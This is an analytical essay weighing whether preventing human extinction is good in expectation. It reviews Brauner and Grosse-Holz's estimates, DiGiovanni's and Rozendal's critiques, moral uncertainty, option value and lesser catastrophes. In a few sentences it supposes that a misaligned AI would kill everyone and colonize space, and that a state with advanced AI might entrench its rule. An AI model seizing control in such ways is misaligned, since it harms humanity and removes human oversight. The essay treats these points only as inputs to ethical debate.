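Brauner and Grosse-Holz also compare the benefit of relieving existing disvalue with the harm of creating more, using numbers they label "wild guesses". They consider only altruistic spending by future agents, which promotes what we would want on reflection, and anti-altruistic spending, which promotes the opposite. They guess that altruistic spending will be 40 times as large. That makes the anti-altruistic share about 1/40, or 2.5%, and they assume that all of it goes into creating new disvalue. They give a 20% probability to the universe already being full of things that matter, and guess that a quarter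 of altruistic spending would then go to reducing existing disvalue. The expected share spent on relief is 0.20 × 0.25 × (1 − 1/40), or about 5%. If a unit of resources relieves as much disvalue as it can create, humanity's descendants would relieve about twice as much as they create in expectation.

DiGiovanni accepts every number except the ratio of 40 to 1. He expects the agents who spread most successfully to favour the existence of more life, so their attempts to help extraterrestrials might include increasing populations, which would also increase intense suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report a similar worry from Brian Tomasik in a footnote. Even if future people came to care about sentience in fundamental physics, Tomasik expects them to make it more vivid, which he would oppose.

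DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be at most 10 to 1. At that ratio, 10% of the spending creates disvalue and 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 4.5% relieves it, so the descendants create more than twice as much disvalue as they relieve. The two amounts are equal at a ratio of 21 to 1. Neither DiGiovanni nor Brauner and Grosse-Holz derive their figures from data, and DiGiovanni agrees that the chance of relieving existing suffering counts in favour of survival.

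The result is just as sensitive to the 20% probability. At the essay's ratio of 40 to 1, halving that probability to 10% lowers relief to about 2.4%, slightly less than the 2.5% that creates disvalue. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also call their result an upper bound, because the universe might contain too little suffering to absorb a quarter of all altruistic spending.

A larger problem is that the estimate leaves out what future agents spend on themselves, assuming that it neither helps nor harms the beings already out there. A reader's comment on *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* gives reasons to doubt this. Humans might enslave or exterminate an alien civilization, or be enslaved by one, and the reader cites European colonialism as a precedent. Even a small harm per unit of spending could cancel the estimated net relief. Suppose that altruistic and anti-altruistic spending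 together make up a tenth of all resources. The net relief is then about 0.24% of all resources. The other nine tenths would cancel it if each unit caused, on average, 0.26% as much disvalue as a unit spent on deliberate cruelty.

The estimate also omits any new suffering among sentient tools. In part 1.2, Brauner and Grosse-Holz say it is unclear how digital minds would fare if their makers were indifferent to them, though they think makers with some moral concern would probably give them good lives. Even if the tools' welfare averaged zero, the omitted harm could be large on the kind of view the estimate addresses, which gives happiness no weight, because the happy tools could not make up for the miserable ones.

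Brauner's ranking is therefore surprising, because the argument he puts first depends on the will argument, which he does not consider very strong on its own. Survivors improve the universe only if their preferences are closer to parallel to ours than to anti-parallel, and on a disvalue-focused view they must be much closer. Part 2.2 adds a new use for good preferences, which is valuable to people who see little point in creating happy beings.

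### Lesser catastrophes and coordination

Part 3 covers the other effects of efforts to prevent extinction. A pandemic, a nuclear war or runaway climate change is far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people and bring down societies than to kill everyone. Measures against these threats are therefore far more likely to avert a lesser catastrophe than to avert extinction.

A catastrophe that humanity survives could still affect the very long term. Brauner and Grosse-Holz fear that survivors competing for scarce resources might develop powerful technologies hastily, and that an arms race in advanced AI could end in a mistake nobody can correct. They also worry that the survivors' values might be worse. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Beckstead, they argue that the present is an unusually promising period of social progress and that we hardly understand what drives it, so we could not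 be confident that it would resume if a catastrophe interrupted it.

Paul Christiano disagrees about the values of a civilization that rebuilt after a collapse. He thinks it would recover most of Earth's altruistic potential, because moral reflection would probably continue and he is willing to set aside his more idiosyncratic judgements. His view weakens the argument about social progress but does not address the danger of a careless race for technology.

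Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that the long-term benefit of preventing lesser catastrophes is about 50% of the benefit of preventing extinction. For example, if an effort averts ten lesser catastrophes for every extinction, and each is 5% as bad as extinction, preventing them adds 50% to the benefit. An optimist who values the main effect at +50 would then value the effort at +75. For a pessimist who values the main effect at −48, side effects worth +24 would still leave the total at −24.

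Brauner and Grosse-Holz do not claim this benefit for work on misaligned AI, because they think such an AI is more likely to kill everyone than to leave survivors who rebuild. They base their case for AI work on what the AI would do with the universe afterwards. Much of their case for work on pandemics and nuclear war comes from preventing disasters that people would survive.

DiGiovanni notes that lesser catastrophes also slightly lower the chance that humanity ever develops the technology to colonize space, which a pessimist might welcome. He still thinks that preventing the catastrophes most likely to damage global cooperation is potentially promising, because if technology kept advancing in a less cooperative world, power struggles could lead to terrible outcomes.

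Brauner and Grosse-Holz count cooperation as the other side effect. A single state or group can start a nuclear war or release a virus, so preventing extinction often requires countries to work together. Even a narrow effort, such as an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, builds cooperation in its own field. They expect a more peaceful and coordinated society to make more careful decisions, particularly about AI, and to be less likely to end up in the worst futures in which humanity survives.

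DiGiovanni accepts that both side effects raise the expected value of preventing extinction, but he objects that anyone who wants them should pursue them directly. The projects that lower extinction risk most efficiently are unlikely to also be the most efficient at preventing lesser catastrophes or building cooperation. Many people in effective altruism choose to put their money towards the risks most likely to kill everyone over those of lesser catastrophes, so they can't also take full credit for averting the lesser catastrophes they chose to neglect.

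This objection is more about priorities than about whether prevention does good, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede part of it. They say narrowly targeted efforts are often more neglected, and so more promising for reducing extinction risk, but have smaller and less certain effects on peace and stability than broad efforts do. The side effects also vary widely between projects. A sealed refuge that keeps a few hundred people alive through a pandemic might prevent extinction, but it wouldn't stop the pandemic or make governments trust one another. A pessimist about space colonization would have much less reason to fund the refuge than to fund a treaty that makes nuclear war less likely.

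## Moral uncertainty and how the verdict varies between moral views

Whether the refuge is worth funding depends partly on how much suffering counts relative to happiness, which many people are unsure about. Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask what the reader would want after reflection, consider leaving some decisions to successors who have reflected more, and finally judge how their arguments add up for people with different moral views. They don't use any of the formal methods philosophers have for handling moral uncertainty, such as giving each moral theory a probability and averaging the values that the theories assign to an action.

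### Leaving the decision to later generations

Preventing extinction has option value because humanity's descendants could study whether to settle space and still decline, whereas extinction would permanently rule out settling it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill had both offered this as a reason to keep humanity going while we are unsure what is valuable. Brauner and Grosse-Holz count only the option not to colonize space, or to stop colonizing it, because their other estimates already allow for future agents learning and changing their plans.

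Deferring to our successors makes sense only if they would decide better than we would, judged by our own reflected preferences. They might have better values, know more about what space colonization would be like, or be more willing and able to act on moral reasons. Their values need not match ours completely. Someone who cares only about X could gain by deferring to agents who care equally about X, Y and Z, if those agents' greater knowledge lets them produce more X. But to forgo space colonization for moral reasons, future agents would have to meet possibly demanding requirements for values, knowledge, unselfishness and coordination all at once. They would have to resist strong economic incentives to expand and stop any single group from colonizing space on its own.

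Agents that good would probably have colonized space in a fairly good way anyway. The worst futures would come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would not refrain from colonizing it. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* makes the same point about dystopias, whose inhabitants would probably lack the ability or the motivation to reflect on whether to continue.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with invented numbers. A person thinks it equally likely that reflection would lead them to a disvalue-focused view or to a "balanced" view that also values creating good things. They also think it equally likely that the future will belong to indifferent actors or to good actors, who have exactly the preferences this person would reach on reflection. The expected value of space colonization in each case is:

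| | Indifferent actors | Good actors |
|---|---|---|
| Disvalue-focused view | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view | −5 | +100 |

With four equally likely cells, the average is −3.75. Good actors who had arrived at the disvalue-focused view would not colonize space, so the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25. The −100 remains because indifferent actors would still colonize. If they somehow refrained as well, the average would be +25, so restraint by good actors alone provides less than a tenth of the improvement that restraint by both groups would.

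The option of leaving the decision to future agents is worth more to someone whose doubts are mainly about ethics. If they trust future agents to be altruistic but don't know how much weight suffering should get, they can expect those agents to work it out. Someone who fears that future agents won't be altruistic gains nothing from the option.

In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave the value of the future a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units, and got an option value of 0.07. For comparison, if the future's value were normally distributed with that interval, a perfect veto over every bad future would be worth about 0.22. They call option value "fairly moderate" and stress that it depends on one's moral and empirical views.

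In his master's thesis at the University of Groningen, *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, Rozendal (2019) also finds little option value. He sorts futures by whether humanity is able to change course and whether it is motivated to. Only a humanity with both can use the option, and such a humanity would rarely need it. He is also less sure than Brauner and Grosse-Holz that the option is good to have, since a small group able to end a terrible civilization might end a wonderful one. They think their kind of option value is very unlikely to be negative, but it comes from altruistic decisions not to settle space, while his comes from decisions to go extinct.

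The agreement is not independent confirmation, because Rozendal cites the essay and writes in a shared extract, *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, that he first learned the arguments from people at the Effective Altruism Foundation, which focuses on reducing suffering. DiGiovanni also accepts the conclusion, but adds that once colonization is under way, people who change their minds will find it much harder to stop the spread of suffering.

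### The most sceptical view

To test their conclusion, Brauner and Grosse-Holz construct the moral view that they think gives the least support to preventing extinction. The view is strongly disvalue-focused, so adding sentient beings to the universe is bad on this view whatever the facts turn out to be. Part 1's case for space colonization therefore no longer applies, at least if the universe is otherwise empty.

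This person's view is also very stable, meaning they don't expect reflection to change it. From their perspective, future agents could then make only empirical discoveries, not moral ones. This reduces option value and the hope that humanity's descendants will discover and relieve suffering that we cannot yet recognize.

Finally, some of this person's reflected preferences are the opposite of most people's, so even thoughtful and altruistic successors would sometimes do what this person opposes. If they found the universe already full of beings that matter, they might make things worse by this person's standards. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention in a footnote that one could ask whether to keep such preferences when most reflective altruists hold the opposite ones, but they leave the question open.

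Even so, some reasons to prevent extinction remain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz rank the side effects from part 3 as the most important, because preventing extinction also means fewer smaller catastrophes and more cooperation. The next most important are the chance of relieving existing suffering, if the view isn't unusual in every respect, and the possibility that other colonizers would be worse. There is also a little option value, because future agents will know more facts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that targeted efforts against extinction would probably look "somewhat unexciting or neutral, with high uncertainty" to this person. Work to prevent misaligned AI would probably still look positive, because such an AI would itself colonize space.

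They don't calculate this result, and nothing guarantees that the remaining benefits are large enough to cancel the harm. The strong pessimist in the earlier examples was still at −24 after the side effects had halved the loss. So "neutral" is a guess about the relative sizes of the benefits and the harm, and a strongly disvalue-focused person could reasonably reach a negative verdict.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote Lukas Gloor, who writes about suffering-focused ethics. He tentatively thinks that the gains in stability and values from reducing extinction risk don't make up for the greater chance of a vast future in which things can go badly wrong. He calls efforts against extinction, except AI alignment, unpromising for people focused on such downsides, and says that some may be negative. They also quote Brian Tomasik, who used to be more hopeful about work on catastrophic risks. He stopped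 supporting it, except for work on AI, because dangers such as malicious biotechnology seemed to him fairly likely to cause complete extinction, relative to their chance of causing only chaos and conflict. He advises negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, to look for projects that more clearly reduce it.

David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, starts from similar values but reaches a different conclusion. He finds it naive to think a negative utilitarian would welcome extinction, since only humans or their successors could end the cruelties of nature on Earth and perhaps take responsibility for the rest of the observable universe. His argument depends on those successors wanting to do this, which Tomasik doubts.

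Rozendal points out that Gloor considers how civilization might recover from a collapse but not disruptions that fall short of one. He thinks such disruptions would be bad on almost any moral view, for much the same reasons as the lesser catastrophes in part 3, and because they could create an opportunity for authoritarian regimes. How much this strengthens the case for reducing extinction risk depends on how common disruptions are compared with extinction. Suppose a pessimist thinks that preventing an extinction does 60 units of harm and preventing a disruption does 1 unit of good. A project that averts 100 disruptions for every extinction then has a net value of +40, but one that averts only five has a net value of −55. Rozendal could not say which ratio is closer to the truth. In a later note on the thesis, he writes that its empirical arguments are "actually not so strong, even though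 they decide the conclusion". He had also come to think that the value of preventing extinction depends less on how good the future will be than on how the preventive work itself changes humanity's course.

### Whether happiness can make up for suffering

DiGiovanni objects to symmetric weighing itself. His main argument is the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's Very Repugnant Conclusion, which compares two possible worlds. The first contains 10 billion people with wonderful lives worth +100 each and no suffering, so its total welfare is 1 trillion. The second contains 100 billion people whose lives are pure agony, at −100 each, and 12 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at +1 each. Its total is −10 trillion + 12 trillion = 2 trillion. On the symmetric total view, the second world is better.

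Most people find this much harder to accept than the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion, because nobody has to live in agony in the ordinary version. It says only that a huge population with barely good lives is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Giving suffering somewhat more weight doesn't avoid the problem. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the agony contributes −100 trillion, but 102 trillion barely good lives still bring the second world's total back to 2 trillion.

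DiGiovanni therefore defends views on which no amount of happiness can outweigh sufficiently intense suffering. Aaron, who co-wrote the Red Team 8 reply, argues for something similar. He notes that utilitarians usually represent each harm by a finite number, such as −2 for a paper cut and −2 billion for a week of torture, but he sees no argument that they must. The happiness needed to justify a harm could instead rise without limit as the harm approaches a certain severity, in which case no amount of happiness would justify a harm beyond that point.

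These views have problems too. If suffering that no happiness can outweigh is made milder in tiny steps until only a pinprick remains, and enough happiness can outweigh the pinprick, then at some step a tiny difference in intensity makes an enormous moral difference. Such a view can also rank a mediocre world above a near-utopia with a tiny risk of one sufficiently terrible experience. DiGiovanni acknowledges this second problem but replies that symmetric views have a similar one, since they can favour a world of universal agony over a world of wonderful lives if the agony comes with a tiny chance of a sufficiently great pleasure.

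Neither side seems likely to win this outright. Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy all five of a set of principles that are each very hard to deny, and DiGiovanni thinks this is a reason to be considerably uncertain. A commenter on his post added that the proof assumes a finite number of slight steps can lead from a very good life to a very bad one. Someone who believes that suffering beyond some threshold can't be outweighed can deny that assumption. DiGiovanni also grants that people may undervalue huge numbers of happy lives because they can't imagine them. But he thinks evolution biases people in the opposite direction, since a species that judged life not worth its suffering would leave few descendants.

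All the predictions in part 1.2 of the essay could therefore be right and the future could still be bad. A civilization that created a thousand times as much happiness as suffering would not satisfy someone who thinks no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering. This alone doesn't show that preventing extinction is harmful, because other colonizers might be worse. DiGiovanni also argues firmly against trying to make extinction more likely. Such attempts could cause lesser catastrophes and would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, and altruists have strong reasons to cooperate with people whose values differ from theirs.

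### Which way moral uncertainty pushes

DiGiovanni agrees that a strongly suffering-focused person who takes other moral views seriously should become more favourable to preventing extinction. But he thinks most people in effective altruism start closer to a symmetric view, and that taking other views seriously should make them less favourable. He cites a remark by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord that some plausible moral views give suffering more weight than happiness and others give it equal weight, but no reasonable view gives it less. Someone unsure between these views should therefore give suffering at least slightly more weight than happiness.

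It is harder to say how far to lean, because moral theories don't share a unit of value. Suppose 80% of future beings have happy lives and 20% have miserable ones, and a person is evenly split between a symmetric view and one on which misery counts ten times as much as happiness. If the symmetric view values a happy life at +1 and a miserable one at −1, the average value per being is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. To average the two views, the person must put them on a common scale. If a happy life is worth +1 on both, a miserable one is worth −10 on the second view, which gives 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 and an overall average of −0.3. If instead a miserable life is worth −1 on both, a happy one is worth only +0.1 on the second view, which gives 0.08 − 0.2 = −0.12 and an overall average of +0.24. The sign of the overall average therefore depends on the choice of scale, even with the same moral views and the same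 facts.

Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord argued that when populations are very large, the total view dominates this kind of average even for someone who thinks it unlikely to be true, because the stakes on several rival theories stop growing. Rozendal shows that the total view doesn't dominate disvalue-focused views in this way if they also add up welfare across everyone, since their stakes grow with the population too. Brauner and Grosse-Holz avoid these calculations by asking how many views support their conclusion. This is easier, but someone drawn to several moral views can't learn from it how much a strong objection from one view should count against mild approval from several others.

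### What the Red Team 8 authors came to believe

Pilz and colleagues wrote their reply for a contest to criticize influential claims, and they committed to the critical side before doing most of the research. Most of them had little background in the subject when they began.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first distinguish extinction events that kill all life on Earth from those that kill only humans, such as a pandemic, because only the first kind would end the suffering of wild animals. They think that animals probably matter most to the value of today's world and that the average animal's life is probably bad. They also cite an estimate that the average person's effect on the environment prevents about 14 million insect-years of life annually. Someone who accepts all this and cares only about the near future might think it good if all life ended but bad if only humans died out.

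Brauner and Grosse-Holz also worry about what survivors might do. Besides the danger that digital minds might suffer, they mention that a state with advanced AI might make its rule and its moral blind spots permanent, and that there may be harms nobody has thought of.

The authors gave their personal probabilities that preventing extinction is good in expectation. One put it at 85%, another at 50%, and a third at 55%, assuming classical utilitarianism is true. A fourth gave 95% for preventing extinction from AI and 75% for other causes. Aaron gave 30% for a hypothetical button that lowers extinction risk and changes nothing else, but 75% for actual efforts to reduce the risk, taken together. The difference comes mostly from AI alignment, which he thinks also lowers the risk of vast suffering. Treating his two figures as independent, he calculated a 52.5% chance (0.7 × 0.75) that preventing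 "all or nothing" disasters such as large asteroid impacts is bad while work on AI and, less certainly, on pandemics is good.

The authors warn that they aren't experts, and one says he is not well calibrated, so the numbers deserve little weight. Aaron's distinction matters more. It matches the difference between parts 1 and 2 of the essay, which evaluate the button, and part 3, which evaluates real projects. Asteroid defence, like the sealed refuge, has few beneficial side effects.

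### The verdict and the competition for resources

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the expected value of efforts to reduce extinction risk from non-AI causes seems "robustly positive". They think it ranges from neutral to extremely positive across consequentialist views. It is extremely positive for people who value creating happy beings, are quite uncertain about ethics, and trust that reflective, altruistic successors will decide well. The restriction to non-AI causes fits part 3, where they credit only non-AI work with preventing lesser catastrophes.

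"Robustly" is too strong if it means that no serious moral view gives a negative answer. Gloor and Tomasik, whom the essay quotes, had already reached negative or doubtful conclusions about most non-AI work. The word is easier to defend if it means only that people with many different views have at least one good reason to support a typical project against extinction.

Reducing extinction risk can have positive expected value without being the best use of money, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz say they are "in no position" to settle whether it is the best use for the effective altruism community. They recommend making it a key part of a portfolio. The rest would include broad work, such as promoting global coordination, and work mainly aimed at improving the future, such as extending moral concern to more beings or preventing the worst outcomes from AI. People with very disvalue-focused views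 would probably prefer work aimed at improving the future.

They favor giving extinction a large share because the work is urgent and highly leveraged. We know of specific risks this century and have reasonable ideas for reducing them, and preventing an extinction makes a difference for millions of years. Making lasting improvements to today's values seems harder. They add in a footnote that work on values could be just as urgent if humanity's values become fixed soon. Anthis, writing for the Sentience Institute, wants to move some resources from "population risks", which affect how many individuals will exist, to "quality risks", which affect how well their lives go.

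In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held an Existential Choices Debate Week on whether extra effort should go to lowering the chance of extinction or to improving the futures in which humanity survives. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, invited forum users to question MacAskill and others. One sample question was whether any way of improving the future has as much support across moral views as preventing extinction does. Promoting cooperation may have such support, since Brauner and Grosse-Holz favour it, as does DiGiovanni.

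MacAskill argued for the second option in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from later that year. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but, if it survives, can expect to achieve only 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Its expected achievement is then 8% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, while making the future as good as possible, with the same risk of extinction, would raise it to 80%, a possible gain 36 times as large. The argument starts from a future with positive value, so it is compatible with the essay's main conclusion. But it does not account for how much progress a given amount of money can buy, which is where Brauner and Grosse-Holz think extinction work has the advantage. MacAskill's answer is that advanced AI and the first decisions about settling space may soon allow people to lock in institutions and values for a very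 long time, which is the situation Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe in their footnote.

A more basic challenge is that we may have no idea whether the long-term future is good or bad on balance. If good and bad futures seem equally likely and equally large, the long-term benefit of survival has an expected value of zero, and a health charity with proven results may do more good with the same money. If we can't assign probabilities, the expected value may be undefined. Option value doesn't help, because keeping options open improves the future only if later agents use them well, and we don't know whether they will.

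Rozendal expects that there are undiscovered considerations, each of which could reverse the sign of the estimate, and that they will be hard to find. He still thinks we should act on our best guess, however fragile, because doing nothing is also a choice, and is wrong according to some moral views. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks the evidence supports no best guess at all.
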